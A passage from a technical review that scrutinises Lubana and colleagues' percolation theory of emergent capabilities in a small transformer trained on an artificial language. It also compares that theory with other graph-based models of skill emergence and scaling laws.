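With "max", the formula would give at least 25% throughout training and 59% by step 100,000, well above what the trained model achieved, so Lubana and colleagues must have meant "min". But the corrected formula still rises after step 10,000, reaching 25% at about step 30,000, when every available pair has been shown four times. The 20% figure is the formula's value at step 10,000 if two showings are enough, not its value for complete memorisation. Lubana and colleagues are therefore comparing a memorising model at step 10,000 with a trained model much later. On equal terms,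 the trained model's lead shrinks to between 5 and 10 percentage points.

The inputs are also rough. The printed grammar produces about two descriptors for every three sentences, rather than one for every four, which would speed up memorisation. Random sampling slows memorisation, because some pairs appear many times before others have appeared four times. Neither correction changes the eventual 25%.

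The descriptive check has a more serious problem. The model writes its own sentence, and the check tests whether the entity and descriptor in it are allowed together. "Allowed" must mean that they belong to the same class, because if only the pairs used in training counted, random guessing would score 1.5%, and the model's early score would not have hovered just above 10%.

But a model that memorised the training pairs and wrote only those would never break a constraint and would score 100%, so the supposed ceiling doesn't apply to this check. A model that wrote a remembered pair only a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed would score about 33%, which is enough to reach the observed score. The result does show that, even late in training, the model gave entities descriptors from the wrong class about two thirds of the time.

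The argument would work for a test in which the researchers choose the pair, and Lubana and colleagues have such a test. They draw a valid descriptor for an entity and check whether it is among the model's 1,800 most likely next tokens (the number of properties in a class). A model that had only memorised the training pairs would rank the 270 properties it had seen with that entity first and fill the other places at random, so it would pass about 22% of the time on pairs drawn uniformly from the class. A score well above that would be evidence of generalisation.

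In a more direct comparison in the preprint's appendix, Lubana and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to sentences that use only pairs from training, and to sentences that use any valid pair, most of which were absent from its training data. The first kind was only very slightly more probable. Once the model had learned the type constraints, it assigned much lower probability to grammatical sentences that break them.

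This is better evidence for generalisation than the 30 to 35%. A model that relied on remembered pairs should have assigned much lower probability to the unseen ones, and so should a perfect predictor of the training text, in which they never occur. The comparison is still somewhat crude, because it averages over whole sentences, many of which have no descriptor, and the sentences that break constraints may have stood out because of their verbs. It also gives little support to the idea that the model first memorised pairs and later switched to generalising, since a memorising stage should have produced a visible gap between seen and unseen pairs.

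The shape of the curve doesn't resolve this either. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on invented biographies listing each person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes. No fact could be inferred from any other. Their model also went through three phases: it quickly learned how common each attribute value was, then plateaued, and finally began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. So a plateau followed by growth, with a delay that lengthens as the data get larger, can appear even when a model can generalise only to new wordings of the same facts.

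### Does learning the rules cause the later jumps?

Lubana and colleagues argue that learning the grammar and the type constraints leads to the jumps on the other tasks. Their evidence is mostly that the model improves on these rules first and on the tasks afterward. They found the same order with 2 classes instead of 10, with 1,800 entities instead of 900, and at 16 vocabulary sizes from 14,800 to 38,800 properties, although the descriptive phase was less prominent with 2 classes. They mostly left conditional generation out of these checks because scoring it lengthened a run from about 12 hours to four days.

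This makes the order reliable, but it doesn't show that learning one skill enables the next. Skills that take different amounts of training would also appear in a fixed order if they were independent.

Varying the number of descriptive properties is a more informative test. Adding properties delayed the descriptive check and the unscrambling of descriptive sentences. It left grammar, the relative check and the unscrambling of verb sentences essentially unchanged, so the extra properties didn't slow down all learning. They may still have delayed the descriptive check and the unscrambling separately. The onset of unscrambling was also delayed much more than the onset of the descriptive check, so the timing of unscrambling must depend on more than learning the classes.

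Unscrambling also may not need the classes. For the sentence in the table, the parts of speech already determine the order, so knowing that subj5 and descriptor1496 belong to the same class doesn't help. The adjective for the entity goes before the subject, "has" comes after the subject, and the adjective for the property goes before the descriptor.

The model does have to copy the right descriptor out of 18,000. By step 10,000, each descriptor has appeared about 18 to 47 times in training, depending on which estimate of descriptor frequency is right, and only about a tenth of those appearances were in unscrambling prompts. Adding properties makes each descriptor rarer still. Descriptive sentences could therefore lag behind because the model learns rare words slowly, even if the classes play no role. Training on a language in which every descriptor goes with every entity would test this.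 If unscrambling still improved at about the same step, learning the classes could not be the cause.

Another way to test for a cause is to change the model itself. Lubana and colleagues mainly compare output scores with each other, while *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) directly measured internal structure in language models trained to fill in masked words. Attention patterns that follow syntax formed before the models became good at difficult grammatical judgements.

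Several experiments have intervened in training. Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposed them on a second model trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau, but it learned more slowly with patterns from the first 1,000 steps than with untrained ones. This is strong evidence that the slow formation of attention patterns caused the delay. Baherwani and colleagues used a similar swap to bring out repetition early, and it also worked for completing patterns and for working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

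Such interventions can also show that a suspected cause only partly explains a sudden change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) held parts of a model's computation fixed throughout training. With attention to the previous token fixed in its final form, the loss still changed suddenly and with a similar profile, so the slow formation of that attention pattern could not fully explain the change.

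The same approach could be tried with the artificial-language model's attention patterns. In the preprint's attention maps, the linking verb and the descriptor attended little to the subject until some point after step 30,000, when attention to it rose substantially. Without attending to the subject, a model can't choose a descriptor that suits it. Imposing the later patterns on a new model would show whether the descriptive phase starts earlier and whether unscrambling improves with it.

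## Does percolation predict when the new capability appears?

When Lubana and colleagues added descriptive properties to their artificial language, the model took longer to start matching entities with descriptors of the right class. They explain the delay with percolation theory, which studies how random links join scattered clusters into one large network. If they are right, the onset time should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. Their learning curves fit that rule fairly well. But the theory predicts an onset far earlier than the one observed, and the obvious ways to correct that prediction also change the square-root rule.

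### Inferring a pair the model has never seen

In the structure graph of the artificial language, every link joins an entity to a property that a training sentence has paired with it. Nodes that can reach each other along links form a cluster. In bond percolation (physicists call a link a "bond"), each possible link is present with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is small, all the clusters are small. When p exceeds the percolation threshold, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a fixed fraction of all the nodes, however large the network is.

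Lubana and colleagues illustrate the idea with three entities and three properties. A 1 marks a pair that occurs in the training data:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No sentence describes a lawyer as stoic. But lawyers walk, men walk too, and men are stoic, so a chain of three links leads from "lawyer" to "stoic". To find such chains systematically, call the table D and compute

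T⁽ⁿ⁾ = (D Dᵀ)ⁿ D

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. The product D Dᵀ counts the properties that each two entities share. Multiplying by D once more counts the routes of three links from each entity to each property, so n = 1 gives:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for the stoic lawyer has gone from 0 to 1. Larger values of n cover longer chains, with 2n + 1 links. The entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 for every n, because no chain connects "ringing" and "lawyer". Lubana and colleagues call T⁽ⁿ⁾ the concept propagation matrix and treat a non-zero entry as marking a pair that the model could infer.

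This standard of evidence is very generous. A single sentence about a walking telephone would join the two clusters, and the matrix would then count ringing as a valid property of lawyers. This can't happen in the artificial language, because its sentences never pair an entity with a property from another class. Its structure graph therefore always has at least ten separate pieces, and a giant component can form only within each class.

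### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a class has E entities and K properties. Start from one entity and follow its links outward. It has about pK links, each to a different property, and each of those properties has about pE links to further entities. Two steps out, the first entity has led to about p²EK new ones, each of which leads to as many again. If p²EK is below 1, the chain soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain can go on growing until it takes in a sizeable share of the network. The threshold is therefore

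p_c = 1/√(EK)

and since there are EK possible links, the number present at the threshold is about √(EK).

The argument assumes that branches don't rejoin, which is nearly true while clusters are small. In *Random Oxford Graphs*, Blasiak and Durrett (2018) reach the same condition for networks that match the chromosomes of two species. They also prove that, in a closely related kind of network, the largest cluster below the threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes.

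In training, links arrive one at a time. *On random bipartite graphs evolving by degrees* (Maitra, 2025) proves a threshold for growing networks in which well-connected nodes attract more links. As that preference approaches zero, its formula also gives a threshold of √(EK) links. When one side of the network has many more nodes than the other, the giant component appears while there are still far fewer links than nodes.

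In the artificial language, each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the percolation threshold is at about 400 links among 1,890 nodes. At that point, an entity has 4.5 links on average and a property has 0.22, and the product of the two averages is 1. Ten classes need about 4,000 links altogether. This total is the square root of 900 entities × 18,000 properties, so it doesn't depend on the number of classes they are divided into.

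To see how the giant component grows above the threshold, let x be the share of entities in it and y the share of properties. An entity is outside only if none of its links leads to a property inside, and the same holds the other way round. With a links per entity and b per property on average,

x = 1 − exp(−ay) and y = 1 − exp(−bx).

When x and y are small, expanding the exponentials gives x ≈ 2(ab − 1)/(1 + b). Since ab equals (p/p_c)², the giant component grows in proportion to p − p_c just above the threshold. Lubana and colleagues get the same linear growth from a longer derivation. The component's size is continuous at the threshold, but its slope with respect to p jumps.

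The figures below are not in the paper; they come from solving the two equations numerically for one class. The last column is the share of all valid pairs whose entity and property are both in the giant component.

| Links seen, as a multiple of the threshold | Entities in the giant component | Properties in it | Pairs it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
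| 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

By twice the threshold, nearly every entity has joined the large cluster. After that, most of the missing pairs involve a property that has not yet appeared in any sentence. The time needed for every property to appear grows with K, not √K, so even in pure percolation, √K scaling describes only the start of the rise.

According to the table, the model should also be able to infer almost 90% of valid pairs once the number of links reaches ten times the threshold. In the experiment, the descriptive check was at about 15% around step 10,000, when the third phase began, and later rose to only 30 to 35%.

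### Lining up the curves

Lubana and colleagues test the theory by measuring how the onset shifts with the number of properties, K. Each training step uses the same number of new sentences, so if the model needs √(EK) links, the number of steps to onset should be proportional to √K when E is fixed. They trained models on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties, then plotted every learning curve against the number of steps divided by √K. If the rule holds, the curves should all bend at the same place on this rescaled axis, which physicists call a collapse of the curves.

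In the descriptive check, the bends lined up, and also when the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800 or used 2 classes instead of 10. An earlier rise in the same measures, when the model learned grammar, did not move with the number of properties, so the square-root relationship applies only to the later rise.

Unscrambling behaved differently. Lubana and colleagues report the following exponents, meaning the power of K by which they had to divide the number of steps:

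| Measure | 900 entities, 10 classes | 1,800 entities, 10 classes | 900 entities, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive check in free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: accuracy | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: probability of the right descriptor | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: rank of the right descriptor | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: log-probability of the whole sentence | 2 | 2 | 2 |

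They checked the accuracy result for 900 entities with a second method. They fitted two straight lines to each curve, took the point where the lines meet as the onset, and got an exponent of 1.4.

The paper does not explain the values of 1.5 and 2, but suggests that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model has to learn. The rank measure gives this some support. On unscrambling prompts, the model's ranking of descriptors improves on the schedule that percolation predicts, while its accuracy improves on a slower one. Learning the classes could therefore be one of several steps in learning to unscramble.

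But an exponent above 1 is hard to explain by the rarity of individual words. With K properties, each descriptor appears in proportion to 1/K, so if the model needed a fixed number of appearances per descriptor, the exponent would be 1. An exponent of 1.5 means that the required number of appearances itself grows as √K. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how transformers learn to draw on a few relevant positions in a text. The researchers' slides report that this takes longer when the data are more diverse and that repetition can speed it up. More properties mean more diverse data, which could delay both tasks without any percolation, though this doesn't obviously explain why the exponent is 0.5 for one task and 1.5 for the other.

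The collapse for the descriptive measures is also less strict than it looks, because the researchers sometimes rescaled the vertical axis too. This is reasonable because percolation theory concerns the size of the largest cluster, which they can't measure directly in a neural network, so they use substitutes such as the probability of a valid descriptor. A model that knows the class and spreads its guesses evenly over 1,800 properties gives each one a probability of 1/1,800, and doubling the number of properties halves it.

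But rescaling both axes makes it easier to get the curves to collapse onto one another. Lubana and colleagues describe the curve for the descriptive check after onset as roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Moving such a line sideways has the same effect as moving it up or down, so only the bend at the start carries information about the exponent. For the average probability of a valid descriptor, they say that any exponent between 0.5 and 1 could give the best collapse, and they choose a value near 0.5 from plots without vertical rescaling.

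Another of the paper's findings fits poorly with an exponent of 0.5. The paper reports a second bend in the losses for unscrambling and conditional generation between 1,000 and 7,000 steps, depending on the number of properties, and reports that this bend coincides with the start of improvement on the type check. The number of properties varied only 2.6-fold, so a sevenfold delay over that range would mean an exponent of about 2. These are rough readings from plots, so they don't overturn the collapse, but this description and the 0.5 exponent can't both be accurate.

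### The threshold comes far too early

The theory gives a number of links as well as an exponent, so it also implies when the capability should appear. Lubana and colleagues don't calculate this. The estimates below use their published settings but are not theirs.

The researchers assume that a quarter of the 128 sentences in each step are descriptive, which gives about 32 pairs of entity and descriptor per step. Hardly any pair repeats at first, so the model reaches the threshold of about 4,000 distinct pairs within about 130 steps, when it has only just begun to write grammatical sentences. The observed onset is on the order of 10,000 steps, after about 178,000 distinct pairs, or 44 times the threshold. The grammar printed in the paper produces more descriptors than the researchers assume, which would make the predicted onset even earlier.

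Percolation may plausibly only make the inference possible, after which the network needs time to learn it. But a fixed learning time would destroy the square-root scaling. The percolation threshold moves from about 115 steps with 14,800 properties to about 185 with 38,800. If learning added 10,000 steps to both, the onsets would differ by less than 1%, and the researchers would have seen no delay. To preserve the scaling, learning would have to take a fixed multiple of the percolation time, around 80 times as long, and nothing in the theory implies that it would.

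### If one sighting is not enough

A small network probably doesn't learn from a single sentence that an entity and a property go together. Lubana and colleagues themselves assume that a model must see a pair at least four times when they estimate what memorisation could achieve. We can add the same assumption to the percolation estimate by counting a pair as a link only once it has appeared R times.

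There are 243,000 available pairs, and after t steps each has appeared λ = 32t/243,000 times on average. The number of times a given pair has appeared follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare independent events. Percolation requires 4,000 links, or 1.7% of the available pairs, so the onset comes when 1.7% of pairs have appeared at least R times.

| Appearances needed (R) | Predicted onset in steps | Exponent on the number of properties |
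|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 7,300 | 0.85 |

With four appearances required, the predicted date is about right, but the exponent rises to 0.85. It rises because the number of available pairs grows in proportion to K, so each pair appears less often and repeats take longer. While λ is small, the chance of at least R appearances is roughly proportional to λᴿ, which gives an exponent of 1 − 1/(2R). For R = 4 this is 0.875, and the exact calculation gives slightly less because λ is by then close to 1.

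If the grammar produces two descriptors for every three sentences, as its printed rules imply, all the dates in the table shrink by a factor of about 2.7, but the exponents stay the same. Matching the observed onset would then take more than four appearances, which would raise the exponent. One version of the theory gives the reported square root and another gives roughly the right date, but no row of the table gives both.

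### If the model can follow only short chains

Percolation counts a pair as inferable no matter how long the chain connecting its two ends is. At the threshold, many of these chains are long, and two entities of the same class share an average of only about 0.01 properties, compared with about 40 once every available pair has appeared.

Lubana and colleagues note that the match with percolation is exact only for unlimited chains, and they estimate how many nodes a shorter chain can reach. Their estimate leads to a different exponent. Let M be the number of links. An entity then has M/E links on average and a property M/K, so chains of 2n + 1 links take an entity to about

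(M/E)ⁿ⁺¹ (M/K)ⁿ

properties. For the model to infer a fixed share of all pairs, this number has to be a fixed share of K. Solving for M gives

M ∝ (EK)^((n+1)/(2n+1)).

If n = 0, the model can't infer any pairs and must see every one directly, so the exponent is 1. Chains of three links, like the one for the stoic lawyer, give an exponent of 2/3, and chains of five give 3/5. The exponent approaches 1/2 only as the chains become very long. In the base setting, limiting the model to three-link chains gives a predicted onset of roughly 1,000 steps, which is later than pure percolation predicts but still too early. If the model also needs to see each pair four times, the estimate rises to about 14,000 steps, with an exponent near 0.87.

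*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact limit on how long a chain of links a simplified transformer can follow when it receives a whole network as input and has to say which nodes are connected. With L layers and non-negative weights, it can handle every network in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3ᴸ links, and it fails on some network where a shortest path is one link longer. A two-layer transformer can therefore follow chains of up to nine links, which would make the exponent 5/9, or about 0.56.

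Short chains would hardly matter if that limit applied to the artificial-language model, but it may not, because that model never receives the network as input. It sees the links one sentence at a time over thousands of steps and has to store them in its parameters, which is a different and probably harder task. Even when the network is given as input, Ye and colleagues found that transformers don't always use the capacity they have. Their ordinary two-layer transformers scored almost perfectly on random networks like those in training but failed on nearly every network made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although no path in these networks was longer than nine links. When too many training networks had paths beyond their limit, the simplified models tended toward a shortcut that counts each node's links. Both kinds of model learned the proper method when the training data was restricted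 to shorter paths.

The language model may be grouping entities whose properties overlap rather than following chains. Lubana and colleagues point out that the threshold for detecting groups in a random two-sided network scales the same way as the percolation threshold. They offer this as support for their account, but it also means that one can't tell from an exponent of 0.5 which of the two processes is occurring.

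A cruder kind of grouping also gives an exponent of 0.5 on the number of properties, but the exponent on the number of entities is 1. Suppose the model can place two entities in the same class only once they typically share one property that it has seen with both. With M/E links each, two entities share about (M/E)²/K properties, so M has to reach about E√K. This takes around 1,300 steps in the base setting.

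### Can the data tell these exponents apart?

As the number of properties rises from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6, an exponent of 0.5 delays the onset by a factor of 1.6 and an exponent of 2/3 by a factor of 1.9. If the true exponent were 2/3 and the researchers divided by √K, the bends at the two ends of the range would be 17% apart, which is between 1 and 2% of the width of a plot with a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000 steps. That gap is too small to see between gradual bends averaged over three seeds.

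An exponent of 0.85 would leave a mismatch of about 40%, or 3% of the width. A careful reader might notice that in a magnified plot, but Lubana and colleagues give no error bars for the exponent of the descriptive check. They say they compared curves by eye because the onset was hard to define by an automatic rule, except for unscrambling. The exponent of 1.5 for unscrambling is clearly distinct, since it means a delay by a factor of 4.2.

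A wider range would help. For exponents of 0.5 and 2/3 to differ by a factor of two in their predictions, the number of properties would have to vary 64-fold. A cheaper test is to change something else. The versions of the theory that agree about properties can disagree about entities and classes, as these estimates of the delay show:

| Assumption | Properties from 14,800 to 38,800 | Entities from 900 to 1,800 | Classes from 10 to 2 |
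|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited chains, one appearance | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | no delay |
| Unlimited chains, four appearances | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Three-link chains, one appearance | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Two entities share one property | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

Lubana and colleagues trained models in all of these settings, but they rescaled each setting's curves separately, so their collapse plots don't show how the onsets differ between settings. Comparing those onsets would test the theory better than adding more properties within the same range. Pure percolation makes the strongest prediction, that cutting the number of classes from ten to two doesn't change when the capability appears. The two-class curves would need careful reading, because guessing between two classes already scores 50%.

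### Connected data and a network that has not yet learned

*Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (Ma, 2026) distinguishes what the data determine from what a network has learned. A transformer reads strings of eleven binary digits and reports, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (the parity). Each string can be split into a left part of five digits and a right part of six. The parity of the whole string depends only on the parities of the two parts, so each training string shows whether its two parts have the same parity. If the parts are nodes and the training strings are links, a chain of links determines whether a left and a right part that never occurred together have the same parity, as in the stoic lawyer example, with parity in place of class.

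There are only 2,048 possible strings, so Ma could check a model's output on all of them. One training set contained 963 distinct strings, which connected all the nodes, so the links determined every answer from the start. Models trained on this set still took time to find the rule. In the 24 runs Ma analysed, accuracy on whole unseen strings first passed 80% between epoch 51 and epoch 168. The structure graph was the same throughout, so it can't explain this threefold difference in timing.

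Ma chose those 24 runs from 30 because in each the model later lost part of what it had learned, again with no change in the data. A later checkpoint showed a recovery in 20 of them. Connectivity can only grow as data accumulate, so a percolation curve cannot dip like this.

In another experiment, Ma took models trained on 64 strings and gave them additional strings that were either new or repeats. Adding more new strings made the graph steadily more connected, but small additions made the learned function more complicated, while large ones made it settle on the parity rule.

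The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* summarises the percolation account as the claim that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. Ma's result contradicts this claim if the links are pairs in the data, but is consistent with it if a pair counts as a link only after the network has learned it. Requiring a pair to appear several times rests on the same idea. Under this second definition, nobody can draw the graph from the data alone, because they would also have to measure which links the model has learned. The forecast would then need much of the information it was supposed to provide.

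For the artificial language, the fit supports using the onset measured in one setting to predict the onset in another. If a model trained with 18,000 properties reaches its onset at 10,000 steps, square-root scaling predicts about 14,000 steps for 36,000 properties. An exponent of 0.85 predicts 18,000, so the choice of exponent matters little when the number of properties doubles. For a hundredfold increase, the predictions are 100,000 steps with an exponent of 0.5, 215,000 with 2/3 and 500,000 with 0.85. The starting figure of 10,000 steps has to come from an actual training run, because the theory alone gives 130.

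## What do other graph models of skills predict?

Lubana and colleagues model entities and properties as nodes in a random network. Other theorists have done the same with skills, or with every input a model might receive, and they disagree about whether capabilities should appear suddenly.

### Texts and the skills they need

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) describes a network with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. Each text is linked to the skills needed to understand it. For example, to work out who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader needs to resolve pronouns, understand causes and know something about demonstrations. The theory assumes that each text requires k skills, drawn at random, and that multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared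 violence?" can test whether a model has understood the text.

These questions connect skills to training loss. Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because writers often have several good choices for the next word. The rest is excess loss, and Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on the questions closely track this excess. They cite experiments showing that excess loss roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold.

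Suppose a model fails on a share θ of all texts, and nobody knows which ones. Since each text draws its skills at random, the failures can't pile up on many skills at once. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of skills fail in at most a share βθ of their texts, provided that

kθ · I(βα, α) > H(θ)

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) and I(x, α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)). The right side reflects how many different sets of texts the model could be failing on. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that random links from any one such set would crowd onto so few skills.

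For groups of skills, the proof bundles texts together. A bundle of two texts counts as failed if either text fails, so at most 2θ of the bundles fail, and the guarantee for pairs is the one that single skills would have at twice the loss. If each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 5% of texts, solving the condition gives these guarantees for 80% of skills or groups:

| Size of group | Failure rate is at most |
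|---|---|
| Single skill | 17% |
| Pair | 31% |
| Group of four | 56% |

When the loss halves, the guarantee that held for single skills holds for pairs. A tenfold increase in scale halves the loss, so it doubles the size of the groups of skills a model can handle equally well. In Arora and Goyal's example, if a model is good at single skills after 10 billion training tokens, a larger model trained on 10 trillion is equally good at most groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are more than 10²⁷ such groups, so the larger model can't have seen most of them in training. Its abilities therefore grow much faster than they would if it had to practise each combination.

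The argument produces no threshold. Excess loss falls smoothly with scale, and the guarantees improve smoothly as it falls, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence". The condition fails when θ is too large, but that limit only marks where the proof begins to apply.

Much of the result follows from how the theory counts failures. A failed text counts against every skill it needs and every group of those skills. If the model fails on 5% of texts and all skills are equally common, the average failure rate is 5% for single skills, for pairs and for groups of four. At most a fifth of each can fail more than 25% of the time. For pairs and groups of four, this average gives a better guarantee than the bundling argument. In this simple case, the average stays the same even if failures depend on the skills in unknown ways, which is the possibility that leads Arora and Goyal to warn against reasoning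 from averages.

The important assumption is that ordinary text already mixes skills at random, so a model that does well on ordinary text does well on these mixtures almost by definition. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the guarantee covers only text like the training data.

They trained no models to test the theory and offered only an example of a chatbot combining several skills on request. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Skill-Mix*. They picked k skills at random from a list, such as metaphor and red herring, and asked a model to show all of them in a few sentences on an uncommon topic, such as sewing. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while three were too many for most other models of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated from the frequency of the skills and topics in ordinary text that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a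 combination absent from its training data. This supports the claim about unseen combinations, but it doesn't test the doubling rule, which would require a series of models that differ only in scale.

### Skills that a model can combine

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models*, link skills directly to each other, and their theory does have a threshold. A model first learns small units of knowledge from texts. It can learn a new unit from a text only if it has already learned every other unit in that text, so learning stops when no text has exactly one unlearned unit. Decoders for some error-correcting codes recover erased symbols in the same way. The number of units a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters.

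Skills depend on these units and come in levels. An advanced skill requires certain skills from the level below. Two skills at the same level are linked once their units have appeared together in enough different pairings and the model has the prerequisites of both. Nayak and Varshney then assume that combining is transitive, meaning that if a model has seen skill A combined with B, and B with C, often enough, it can combine A with C. The stoic lawyer example used the same inference, with entities and properties instead of skills.

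Under this assumption, a model can combine any skills that lie in the same cluster. If skills have c links on average, the share g of skills in the giant component satisfies

g = 1 − exp(−cg)

which has a solution above zero only when c exceeds 1. A task that needs m random skills succeeds if all of them are in the giant component, so its success rate is at least gᵐ. The table gives the result for tasks that need four or eight skills.

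| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant component | Success with four skills, at least | Success with eight skills, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 78% | 61% |

This combines percolation with the product rule of Okawa and colleagues, but each factor is now the chance that a skill is connected to the rest, rather than the chance that the model has learned it. A model can therefore have all four skills and still fail to use them together. Unlike the product rule alone, this also explains why the factors rise at the same time, since they all depend on the same giant component.

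However, the multiplication makes the threshold less sharp. Just above one link per skill, g grows roughly in proportion to c − 1, so success with four skills grows roughly as the fourth power of c − 1 and stays close to zero at first. It reaches 10% at about 1.5 links per skill and 90% at about 3.7, so the rise covers a wider range of links per skill than the flat stretch before it.

Nayak and Varshney's curves, plotted against model size, show a much sharper step. Most of that sharpness must come from the rule that skills must appear together many times. In their numerical example, each level has 1,000 skills, and a pair at the middle level must appear together about 33 times. If joint appearances follow a Poisson distribution and the prerequisites are in place, success with four skills rises from 10% to 90% when the average number of joint appearances per pair rises from 18.5 to 19.7.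 If only one appearance were required, the average would have to rise by a factor of about 2.5 for the same gain. The steepness therefore depends on the required number of joint appearances, which Nayak and Varshney chose for illustration and nobody has measured in a language model.

The levels explain why performance can plateau as models grow. Higher levels need more joint appearances and more prerequisites, so each level crosses its threshold at a larger model size than the one below. The success rate on a task that draws on several levels is an average of their curves. Performance rises smoothly if those levels are spread evenly around one value, but rises, stalls and rises again if they fall into separate groups. In one example, 40% of the subtasks need skills around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95, so accuracy plateaus near 40% and 80%.

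Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further jumps. But the theory can fit almost any rising curve if one is free to choose the levels after seeing the model's scores. To make it predictive, someone would have to determine the levels a task needs beforehand.

The results on jumps and plateaus come from derivations and numerical examples, not from trained models. Nayak and Varshney also predict that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion as computing budgets grow, and they compare this prediction with published data. It agrees with the rule DeepMind found with its Chinchilla language models. In that comparison, one "text" is 800,000 tokens long, about the length of *War and Peace*, and involves six units of knowledge on average. Such a text is clearly a mathematical convenience, so the agreement is weak evidence about how models learn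 from real documents.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the framework to models that reason step by step, treating reasoning as a random search through the skill network. According to their analysis, reasoning can produce a sudden gain on a task where increasing model size alone had stopped helping. They show the theoretical jumps and plateaus next to published curves from real models. The shapes are similar, but this is weak evidence for such a flexible theory.

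### Data that form clusters

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, applies percolation to the data themselves. The nodes are possible inputs on a d-dimensional grid, and a link joins two neighbouring inputs if they require the same behaviour. A cluster is therefore a subtask, such as writing Python or choosing chess moves. Brill assumes that the links are random, reasoning that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the world it describes.

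When d is large, the percolation threshold is at a link probability of about 1/(2d − 1). At the threshold there are clusters of every size, and the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), so the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to 1/k². This gives a smooth scaling law, a rule for how loss falls with scale. If a model has fully learned the n largest clusters, the remaining loss is the sum of 1/k² over the rest, which is about 1/n. M training examples typically include the clusters that each make up more than about 1/M of the data. There are about √M of these, so the remaining loss is proportional to 1/√M.

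Well above the threshold, one cluster holds nearly all the data. Loss still falls smoothly, but now because the model approximates a single complicated function more and more closely, which is very slow in high dimensions. Brill suggests that the datasets people use are close to the threshold, because far below it there is little to generalise from and far above it learning is too inefficient. This is a plausible argument about which datasets people select, but the theory has no mechanism that would bring data to the threshold.

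The predicted exponents only loosely match those of language models. For data, the theory predicts 0.5, while fits to the Chinchilla results give 0.28 or, in a reanalysis, 0.37. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. For model size, the fitted value is about 0.35, and the theory predicts either 1 or 0.39, depending on how one converts parameters into usable capacity. The model-size comparison can't count for or against the theory until that conversion is settled.

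Percolation need not produce a sudden capability here, because the link probability is a property of the task and does not change during training. A larger model or a longer run adds clusters and refines the ones already learned. Many clusters improve in parallel, so performance on a task that relies on several of them should improve smoothly. Even a task that relies on one cluster may not show a visible jump. In Brill's simulations, loss on a single cluster stayed at the level of guessing until the model had seen between 1 and about 20 examples from it. After that, halving the loss took four times as many examples. Performance can still improve abruptly at the smallest model size that learns a relevant cluster.

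Discrete structure in the data can thus coexist with smooth learning curves. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, predicts that a network trained on such data should develop features, or internal variables, that reflect this structure. Context features should identify the cluster an input belongs to, and component features should locate the input within that cluster. Large clusters contain smaller ones, so context features should form a hierarchy. Researchers have found neurons in language models that respond to French text or to patent documents, and coarse features that split into finer ones when the extraction method allows more features. Brill describes the agreement between these findings and the predictions as qualitative, and many other theories of data with nested categories would predict the same.

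The tests so far have covered these data models but not sudden onset. To check the scaling laws, Brill used a program that predicts each point from its nearest known neighbour. Results on 50 random datasets matched the theory well, but the program was given the whole network and every point's cluster, so it did not have to discover any structure.

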